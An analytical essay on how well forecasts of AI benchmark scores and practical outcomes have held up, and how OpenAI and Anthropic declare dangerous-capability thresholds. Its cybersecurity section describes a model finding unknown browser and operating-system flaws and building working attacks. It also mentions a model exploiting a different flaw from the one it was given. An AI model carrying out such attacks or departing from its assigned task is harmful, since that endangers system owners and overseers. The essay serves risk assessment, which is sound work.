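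Recent news can also turn an underprediction into an overprediction. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 people on the AI Digest leaderboard answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 answered afterwards. The median FrontierMath forecast was far too low in the earlier group and somewhat too high in the later one. Binksmith and colleagues found that RE-Bench forecasts were also generally higher after the announcement. If the survey had closed before the announcement, its agentic forecasts would probably have been lower, making the overprediction on SWE-bench Verified smaller and the underpredictions on Cybench and OSWorld larger.

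Another possible explanation for the forecast errors in the practical trials has nothing to do with AI. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined forecasts for 100 research projects and found that people on average overestimate how much a treatment will change an outcome. Forecasters in both the laboratory trial and METR's first developer trial were predicting this kind of effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, which is consistent with the virologists' inaccurate forecasts. But overestimating treatment effects can't explain all of the error, because forecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory without AI, which is not a treatment effect.

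### The same respondents on several benchmarks

The AI Digest survey removes many of these differences because it asked one group to forecast every benchmark for the same date. All the questions were optional, so not everyone answered every one. Epoch AI counted between 345 respondents (Cybench) and 380 (RE-Bench) per benchmark.

In log-odds, the error was +0.03 on FrontierMath and averaged +0.35 on the three agentic benchmarks with percentage scores, a difference of about 0.3. Errors on the agentic benchmarks alone ranged from −0.55 on SWE-bench Verified to +1.03 on Cybench, a spread about five times as wide. The differences between those two benchmarks therefore mattered more than whatever separated them from the mathematics problems. FrontierMath also can't represent exams in general, because it is a single benchmark and its accurate median came from averaging over two inaccurate groups.

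Distance from the top of the scale may partly explain the difference in forecast error. The next table shows the survey's figures as gains in log-odds from the starting scores that Epoch AI lists.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Cybench | 35% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.53 | 2.10 |

Respondents expected the largest gain on SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting score, but it gained the least. Cybench and OSWorld gained almost the same amount. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that people extended a period of fast growth into a range where progress is harder.

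The Epoch Capabilities Index helps to explain how one surprise can produce errors of different sizes. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. Epoch AI then fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which in its simplest form is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (C − d)))

The log-odds of a model's score are k × (C − d), where C is the model's general ability, d is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and k is how steeply the log-odds rise with ability. If models turn out 5 index points more capable than expected, the error in log-odds is 5k.

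With a hypothetical k of 0.16, the error is +0.8. If the forecast were 50%, the result would be 69%, and if the forecast were 88%, the result would be 94%. On a benchmark with a curve twice as steep, a forecast of 50% would be followed by a result of 83%. The same misjudgment of general ability could therefore look like a small mistake (6 percentage points), a medium one (19) or a very large one (33).

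A surprise in general ability alone would give all three errors the same sign, so it can't explain why the survey respondents' forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. The respondents must also have misjudged something specific to each benchmark, or the benchmarks must have measured ability imperfectly.

### Faults in the benchmarks

There is good evidence that SWE-bench Verified is an imperfect measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that was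 not in the problem description. The remaining 7 had other faults.

These 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble with, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble. Some of the other 362 problems may also be faulty, so 16.4% is a minimum. It is already well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

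The survey's median forecast of 88% may have been achievable despite the faulty problems. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the maximum score would be 83.6%, but models have passed at least 17 of the 82. In Epoch AI's own tests, 87% of all the problems were solved by at least one model, so even if all 65 unsolved problems were faulty, the other 17 faulty ones had been passed. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, one model could in principle reach 89.8%.

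A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, which AI companies also use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. On a problem from Django, a tool for building websites, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model had apparently learned about it from the release notes for a later version of Django.

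Faulty tests therefore pushed scores down while leaked answers pushed them up. The record of 80.9% means about 404 solved problems. If 31 of those had faulty tests, the model solved 373 of the 418 problems without faulty tests, or 89%. If none did, it solved 97%. Both figures are above 88%, although leaked answers may have inflated them. Respondents had to forecast the published score and overpredicted it, but this error is poor evidence that they overestimated how well models can write code.

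Faulty tests can explain only a small part of the error in *AI 2027*'s mid-2025 forecast. The best score at that time, 74.5% according to the AI Futures Project, was 9 points below even the strict ceiling of 83.6%, and models beat that score within months.

A different problem with OSWorld is that its tasks kept changing. Epoch AI found that an update in July 2025 affected most of the task instructions, and that about 10% changed again afterwards. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live web pages. Respondents therefore forecast a score on one version of the test, but the result came from another. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the score, since a clearer instruction makes a task easier but a redesigned website can make it impossible.

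Epoch AI also estimated that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, it estimated, a model can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. The people who gave low forecasts could therefore have been right that models read screens poorly.

The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, so it doesn't show whether the forecast of 1.1 for all seven was too high or too low. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on those five. The forecast would have been right if the model had averaged about 1.03 on the missing two. If it had averaged 0.6 on them, its overall score would have been 0.98, and the forecast would have been too high.

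FrontierMath's faulty problems, which Epoch AI addressed only after the survey's question had resolved, may also have lowered scores. The FrontierMath forecast, the survey's most accurate, may therefore have slightly underestimated what models could do. Given these flaws and the outdated starting score that respondents saw for Cybench, none of the survey's agentic results is clear evidence that people expected too much of the models.

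### How many independent results are there?

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so five forecasts can provide much less evidence than five independent tests. Epoch AI compared how models rank on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The gap would probably be larger if mathematics and coding depended on separate abilities.

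If forecast errors were correlated as strongly as these rankings, the number of independent results would be roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 5 benchmarks and r = 0.73, this gives about 1.3 independent results, but the correlation between errors is probably lower. Some of Epoch AI's benchmarks cover models released years apart, and a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost anything. That raises the correlations without showing much about a single year. The survey's errors also had different signs. On the other hand, Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to others, so respondents' optimism or caution would affect several errors at once. The true number of independent results is unknown, but it is certainly less than five.

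Some statistical evidence suggests that agentic tasks form a separate group. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks, accounts for about half of the variation. Another accounts for much less, and models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, including OSWorld, but poor at video, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems.

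The author's colleague noticed that this weaker pattern describes Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that fit it best were all versions of Claude, and the five that fit it worst were all from OpenAI. The pattern may therefore reflect what one company chose to work on rather than a natural division between kinds of task. It is also only borderline significant, and the analysis used estimates for many missing scores.

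### Sudden jumps

If the kind of task does affect forecasts, sudden jumps in scores are the most obvious candidate for the cause on exams. Google's Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% in a single release, which no trend line would have predicted.

Jumps can produce a bias even when forecasters make no mistake. Suppose that each year a benchmark has a one-in-four chance of gaining 40 points and otherwise gains 5. The correct median forecast is a gain of 5 points, which will be right in three years out of four and 35 points too low in the other, for an average error of +8.75 points. Most of the graded forecasts are medians, so we should expect some underprediction on average if jumps are large and fairly rare. A forecaster who reported the mean, 13.75 points, would have no bias over many years but would be wrong every year.

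A jump can also lead forecasters to predict too high afterwards, because it makes the recent trend look steeper than it is. Steinhardt's straight line through Minerva's result overshot the next year's MATH score by 15.5 points, and forecasts for FrontierMath made after o3 were also too high. So if scores move in jumps, forecasts should be too low on average, with large errors in both directions.

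Jumps in performance would explain a difference between exams and agentic tasks only if they were more common on exams, and there is little evidence of that. On agentic tasks, METR's estimate of the longest 50% time horizon jumped from under 5 hours to about 12 hours with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which made Ajeya Cotra's forecast look too low within weeks.

### Training aimed at a benchmark

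AI companies can raise their score on a particular benchmark by training on similar problems, which is easiest when a computer can check the answers. Forecasters who consider only general progress will then predict scores that are too low. But forecasters can also expect this training and overestimate its effect, as some respondents apparently did on SWE-bench Verified.

How much this matters depends on why models tend to improve at everything together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, unrelated tasks depend on one underlying ability, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, companies have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, as is the money companies spend on training data for particular industries.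 The author considers neither conclusive.

If the difference in forecast error depends on where companies direct their effort, we would expect forecasters to underestimate scores that companies work hard to raise, and to overestimate practical results if they infer them from those scores. This distinction doesn't match the one between exams and agentic tasks, because SWE-bench Verified is agentic and companies have trained for it intensively. Like a mathematics exam, it has a fixed set of problems and automatic marking. A real software project has neither. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require work on several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

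### Errors over many steps

Unlike short questions, long tasks can fail because one mistake ruins everything that follows. If a model must complete all n steps of a task and succeeds at each independently with probability p, its chance of finishing is pⁿ. With a 99% chance of success per step, it has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
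|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 73% |

The last column uses the average number of tool calls that one leading model made per task on OSWorld 2.0.

A forecaster who sees a model do well on 10-step tasks and expects similar results on 100-step tasks will overpredict. But someone who sees 37% on the long tasks and expects only gradual improvement may underpredict, because halving the per-step error rate raises the score to 61%. Because per-step errors compound, we should expect larger forecast errors on long tasks, but they could be in either direction.

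The independence assumption is often wrong, because models can fix some of their mistakes. An agent may recover if it notices the mistake, can undo it and has enough steps left. A failed command, for example, usually returns an error message. If a model with a 1% error rate corrects four out of five mistakes, only 0.2% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Models can't correct mistakes they don't notice, such as the forgotten constraints and missed messages on OSWorld 2.0.

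According to Epoch AI, most tasks in the original OSWorld take fewer than ten steps, so compounding probably had little effect on forecasts for that benchmark. It should matter more for the long workflows in *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where, according to Epoch AI, the main scoring rule requires an agent to pass all of a task's checkpoints.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 allow a rough check of the simple formula. The best model in June 2026 had a partial score of 54.8%, which is roughly the share of checkpoints it passed. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have completed a 27-checkpoint task about once in 11 million attempts. It completed 20.6% of the tasks, so its successes and failures must have been clustered, perhaps because some tasks were easy throughout and an early mistake in a hard task could make the model fail many later checkpoints.

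Fithian's analysis of time horizons is another reason to doubt that errors compound steadily. If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, a 95% success rate on 2-minute tasks would fall to 46% on 30-minute tasks. But Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises over that range. Forecasters who want to allow for compounding need evidence about how often models recover from errors on the tasks in question, because the number of steps alone is a poor predictor of failure.

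### Users and physical work

When a person has to use a model's advice, the result also depends on that person, so anyone who forecasts a practical result from the model's own test scores will probably overestimate it. The best evidence comes from the computer-based biology tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, where models working alone often scored higher than novices who had the models' help.

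In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, even though a photograph of dying cells might have helped a model find the problem. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at growing cells, which is some evidence against the idea that the novices failed because they used the models badly. But struggling participants may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

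Some of the limits came from the models. They gave participants workable instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend fragments and chemicals, and they often made mistakes. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. A more skilled user might have caught the models' errors, but better prompting alone might not have prevented them.

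The trial's all-or-nothing scoring made partial help hard to see. Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached every step except the final one in assembling DNA. Someone who correctly expected AI to help at nearly every step could still have badly overestimated how many people would finish. The same problem would affect forecasts of any long task scored this way, including one that a model does alone.

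Physical work adds difficulties that a simulation can leave out. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's HAI research institute, reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, compared with 89.4% on a set of simulated tasks. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of moving from simulation to the real world, and people did the physical work in the laboratory trial. Still, the gap suggests that forecasts of real-world robotics based on simulated scores will be far too high.

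Overprediction caused by inexperienced users may not last. People can learn to use a model better, and Righetti notes in his post for METR that outside developers may need months to build tools around it. Practical results could therefore improve for some time after a model's release, even if the model doesn't change.

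## Which kind of test do dangerous capability thresholds resemble?

Most dangerous capability thresholds describe practical outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have set levels at which a model could help someone make a known biological weapon or greatly speed up its developer's research. Developers seldom measure such outcomes directly before releasing a model. OpenAI relies heavily on exam-style questions for biology, but mostly uses agentic tasks for cybersecurity and AI research.

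This mismatch matters for forecasts because a company can rely largely on test scores when it declares that a threshold has been reached. If people underestimate exam scores and overestimate how much AI helps in a laboratory, the declaration could come earlier than they expect, while the ability itself could arrive later than they expect.

### Capability and declaration

A model may have a dangerous ability before its developer says so, and a developer may announce that a model has reached a threshold when it has not. A forecast therefore needs to specify whether it is about the capability or the announcement.

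OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can recommend treating the capability threshold as crossed, conclude that the model falls short, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The framework calls for a holistic judgement of all the evidence, so reaching an indicative threshold doesn't determine the decision by itself.

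OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the company must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and the safeguards must then also cover its development. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

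A developer that can't show a model is safe may declare a threshold reached as a precaution. The probability of a declaration is then:

P(declared) = P(declared | able) × P(able) + P(declared | not able) × P(not able)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that next year's models will have a dangerous ability. The developer would make the declaration 95% of the time if the models had the ability, and 40% of the time if they didn't, because high test scores would make it hard to rule out. The probability of a declaration is then 9.5% + 36%, or about 46%. If the developer makes the declaration, the chance that the models have the ability rises only to about 21%. Grading the 10% forecast against the declaration would make it look much too low, even though it was a reasonable forecast of the ability.

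Declarations can also come late, since companies judge their own models and a declaration can delay a release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the safety level Anthropic chose for that model, but he thought the company's process for choosing was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

Safeguards sometimes begin before a formal declaration. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It expanded its monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The formal declaration came 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Someone planning safeguards would have needed to forecast the August date, when the possibility of a dangerous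 ability first changed what the company did.

### Biology and chemistry

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The framework compares this help with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Active Site's laboratory trial comes close to testing this, and it found no statistically significant benefit from AI on its main measure. However, its control group had the internet of 2025. If online resources improved in those four years, the framework's comparison would show a larger effect than the trial's.

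The tests that OpenAI reports for this level are much further from laboratory work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four sets of questions about laboratory procedures, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI based the indicative thresholds on human experts' performance. It reports two scores for Astra because the model refuses some questions, and the higher score counts every refusal as correct.

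| Question set | Number of questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but its pass on hands-on knowledge depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, so Astra would probably have passed if it had answered everything, unless it refused the harder questions. The choice of score can also reverse the sign of a forecast error, since a forecast of 75% would be an overprediction by one score and an underprediction by the other.

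OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and notes that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. It thinks two of the three tests that Astra passed may be close to saturation, where a test can no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI also draws on outside testing and earlier laboratory studies, but question scores are the main published evidence for this classification.

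Even so, a high exam score doesn't immediately lead to a declaration. OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team of virologists by April 2025, yet OpenAI recalls that its models were still approaching the High level in June. The company declared the High level before the end of the year, roughly two to eight months after the exam result. A forecaster who correctly predicted the virology score would still have needed to predict how OpenAI would interpret it.

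A model reaches the Critical level if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI tests for this level by asking models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how a small change to a human protein will affect its function. These tests mix features of exams and agentic work. The model can use data and computing tools, but it doesn't run the experiment, and its score depends on how well its predictions match results that scientists already have.

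Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four Critical tests. On the one about protein shells used to carry genes into cells, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529, both below the threshold of 0.600. On the human protein test, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, still below the threshold of 0.60. But in SecureBio's testing, a pre-release version of Astra set a record on the Virology Capabilities Test. This fits the idea that exam scores can rise faster than abilities closer to real research. However, SecureBio also saw gains on agentic work. In one test, AI agents had to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

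Past forecasts are a poor guide to when a model will pass these tests, because OpenAI introduced three of the four with Astra. OpenAI based their thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change both the thresholds and the methods. A forecaster could predict scientific progress accurately and still be wrong about when OpenAI will declare that a model has passed, because OpenAI had changed a threshold.

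Anthropic also distinguishes between making existing chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and making novel ones (CB-2). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human experts.

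Anthropic's reasoning on CB-2 is thus closer to judging practical work than to grading an exam. A model could answer more questions correctly without moving Anthropic closer to declaring CB-2 if it still made the mistakes that would stop it from replacing an expert. Forecasts of exam scores should therefore be more useful for predicting OpenAI's High level than CB-2.

### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the tests have moved towards the outcomes that the thresholds describe. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of important security flaws. It meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems (ones with strong extra protections)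 without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI used to assess the High level partly with capture-the-flag puzzles, the type of hacking contest used in Cybench, but has retired them because its models saturated them. AI Digest respondents underpredicted results on Cybench, and their error is therefore relevant to forecasts of the High level. It is less relevant to forecasts of the Critical level, for which OpenAI uses harder and more realistic tests.

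| Test | What the model works on | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs to analyse, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 | 9 |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges, nearly all with previously unknown flaws | 1 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges in real software and hardware | 34 | 86 |

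Astra solved almost everything on the first two tests but fewer than half of the challenges on the others, which involve mostly unknown flaws or real products. A forecast of "cyber capability" that doesn't name the test could therefore be badly wrong or nearly right, depending on which result the grader chooses.

The scoring rule also matters. Irregular, a security company that ran CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber for OpenAI, found that Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. The number of scenarios solved at least once may matter most for an attacker who can retry without consequences, while the average success rate is more relevant to an attack that has to work the first time.

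The UK AI Security Institute also tests models on long simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a network. Because errors can compound over so many steps, a short contest puzzle could make the same model look much more capable. But simulations also have limits, since a real organisation may have staff who notice an intrusion and respond.

High benchmark scores can also reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit publicly known flaws. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws inflated this result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI built a second version with 20 more recently published flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor and discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

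The most important evidence for the Critical declaration came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas or directing its research. Astra discovered unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also built a working attack on the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

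These trials count as practical outcomes because the flaws were real and there was no answer key. It is less clear whether they meet the Critical definition, which requires success against many hardened systems. OpenAI's expert-led trials covered a browser and an operating system. Irregular reported successful attacks on a somewhat broader set of targets: browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges on FrontierCyber.

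The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's trials used the model's highest effort setting and up to 64 helper agents, and the testers may have meant different things by "hardened". A forecaster who had predicted that no model would meet the Critical wording in 2026 could still cite Irregular's results in defense, but a prediction that OpenAI would not declare Critical that year was wrong.

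OpenAI reached its two cyber levels, High and Critical, about seven months apart. It first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and described this in the system card as a precaution. On 1 September, it declared that the Critical level had been reached. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete had doubled every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute once estimated, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.8 over those seven months. The names of the levels don't show how close together they are, so a forecaster who assumed years between High and Critical could have badly misjudged when Critical would be reached, even if they had the rate of progress right.

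Anthropic does not use the same levels, so comparing the companies is difficult. It reports its cyber tests separately from those for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. Anthropic found no indication that Claude Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. This doesn't establish that the model is weaker than Astra, because the companies used different tests and definitions. Anyone asking when AI will reach a Critical cyber level needs to specify which company's level they mean.

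### AI research

The AI research thresholds are the most clearly about productivity. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect, compared with 2024, is the same as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign would be an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. Another would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for example every four weeks, for several months.

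These definitions depend on how much a whole company gets done, so no benchmark can directly show that a model has met them. OpenAI instead tests Astra on agentic tasks related to research. The most realistic test contains 41 problems from the company's own experiments, mostly bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 78%, below the indicative threshold for High.

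Other tests are further from the work of building a leading model. In one, Astra has a single graphics processor and tries to train a small language model faster. The score is the share of training time it saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

The best human solution scores 72.4%, meaning it takes 27.6% of the original time and is about 3.6 times as fast. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI notes that success on such a small task doesn't show that a model can plan and run training at the largest scale. The company concluded that Astra remains below High for AI self-improvement.

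A simple calculation shows why strong results on parts of the work may not add up to a large gain overall. If AI speeds up a share s of research time by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If coding takes 30% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.37 times as fast. To double the overall pace, AI would have to make about 56% of the work ten times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, that share would have to be at least half. The formula leaves out some benefits, such as choosing better experiments, which would reduce the total work. Even so, it shows how a forecaster could be right about coding benchmarks or time horizons and still expect far too much acceleration.

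Anthropic measures the pace of development more directly. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and had not dramatically accelerated development. By September, it was checking for a specific figure, a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It found no such doubling that it could attribute to AI, and judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its researchers. Outside testing supported this conclusion.

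A newer result makes that conclusion look less secure. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and published its findings on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anthropic's threshold requires AI to be the cause of the speedup, so METR's finding does not by itself mean that the company has crossed it. More computing power or more staff can also make a company faster. If those changes alone would have made Anthropic 1.4 times as fast, AI would account for a further factor of about 1.4. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI a year earlier, so a comparison with work done entirely without AI could show a larger effect. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the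 company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of METR's report, which makes the findings harder for others to check.

The latest published finding on Anthropic's research threshold appears to be the one from September. Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions safety evaluations but no new threshold. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company's position could change soon.

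Of the three fields, AI research is where a benchmark forecast could most easily be accurate but irrelevant. In METR's first developer trial, experts expected AI to save almost 40% of the time on software tasks, which instead took 19% longer with AI. But a company that measures its own pace could also find a large acceleration that no benchmark predicted, for instance if its staff found better ways to use existing models.

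### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

Few forecasts about threshold declarations can be graded yet. The AI Digest survey, which closed in January 2025, asked respondents to estimate the chance that each of four risk ratings in the first version of OpenAI's framework would rise during 2025. That version, published in December 2023, rated each category of risk on a scale from low (not yet a significant problem) to critical (the highest level of concern). Epoch AI reports the outcomes.

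| Risk category | Increase | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No result, because OpenAI removed the category |

The three forecasts with results implied a total of about 1.6 expected increases, and all three increases happened. This is weak evidence of underprediction. If the forecasts were correct and the events were independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time. The events were probably linked, since one strong model can raise several ratings, and this would raise the chance of all three happening to at most 30%.

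The errors of +40, +70 and +35 percentage points average +48, but this average is misleading because any event that happens gives a positive error unless the forecaster was certain of it. Someone who correctly assigns 65% to many events will record +35 on about two thirds of them and −65 on the rest, for an average of zero. Three events are too few to show whether the positive and negative errors would have balanced out. Checking whether events with forecasts near 50% happen 75% of the time would take more than 20 independent questions.

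A more suitable measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. The three forecasts score (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3, or about 0.26. This is slightly worse than the 0.25 the respondents would have scored by answering 50% every time, entirely because of the biological question.

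The persuasion question shows how much the number of increases can depend on a revision to a document. If OpenAI had kept the category and left its rating at medium, three of the four increases would have happened. The forecasts imply about a 28% chance of three or more, so that result would hardly have been surprising. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm, a decision unrelated to whether models had become more persuasive.

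The same revision affected the other questions. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work. After 15 April, it could no longer raise anything from low to medium, so the answers to the cyber and autonomy questions depended on what had happened by then or on how the graders translated the new levels. OpenAI also divided model autonomy into three categories and moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the group it tracks most closely.

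The definition of High for biology changed too. Under the 2023 framework, a model could reach High by helping an expert develop a new threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. The 2025 version moved new threats to Critical and kept help for novices as the definition of High. Epoch AI found that many respondents had expected new threats to be hard for models to develop. They may have been right, but the criterion about novices was enough for the rating to rise. Even so, the increase is weak evidence that respondents underestimated the capability, because OpenAI still described its High rating for biology as precautionary in September 2026.

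Anthropic has also changed its definitions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Forecasts about those thresholds from before August may therefore refer to different standards from the ones Anthropic applied in September. A forecasting question can avoid some of this trouble by quoting the definition in full and stating how the question will be resolved if the company changes it.

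### How the thresholds compare

All of the thresholds below describe practical outcomes, but the evidence behind them varies too much for one type of forecast to suit them all. The declaration of OpenAI's High level for biology most resembles an exam result. OpenAI came closest to testing the practical outcome itself for its Critical level in cybersecurity.

| Threshold | Practical outcome in the wording | Main published tests | What prompts a declaration | Latest status |
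|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology and chemistry, High | Novices create known threats | Knowledge benchmarks | Precaution when question scores are high | Declared |
| OpenAI biology and chemistry, Critical | Experts develop new threats, or AI makes a threat on its own | Predicting laboratory results, with tools | Judgement after scores pass provisional thresholds | Not reached |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Making known weapons | The company's set of evaluations | The company's judgement | Treated as reached |
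| Anthropic CB-2 | Making novel weapons | The same set, with attention to failures in expert work | Judgement that a model can substitute for scarce experts | Not reached |
| OpenAI cyber, High | Large-scale attacks with fewer bottlenecks | Agentic benchmarks, including contest puzzles | Precaution | Applied since February 2026 |
| OpenAI cyber, Critical | Attacks on hardened systems without human help | Agentic benchmarks and trials on real software | Positive evidence, including expert-led trials | Declared in September 2026 |
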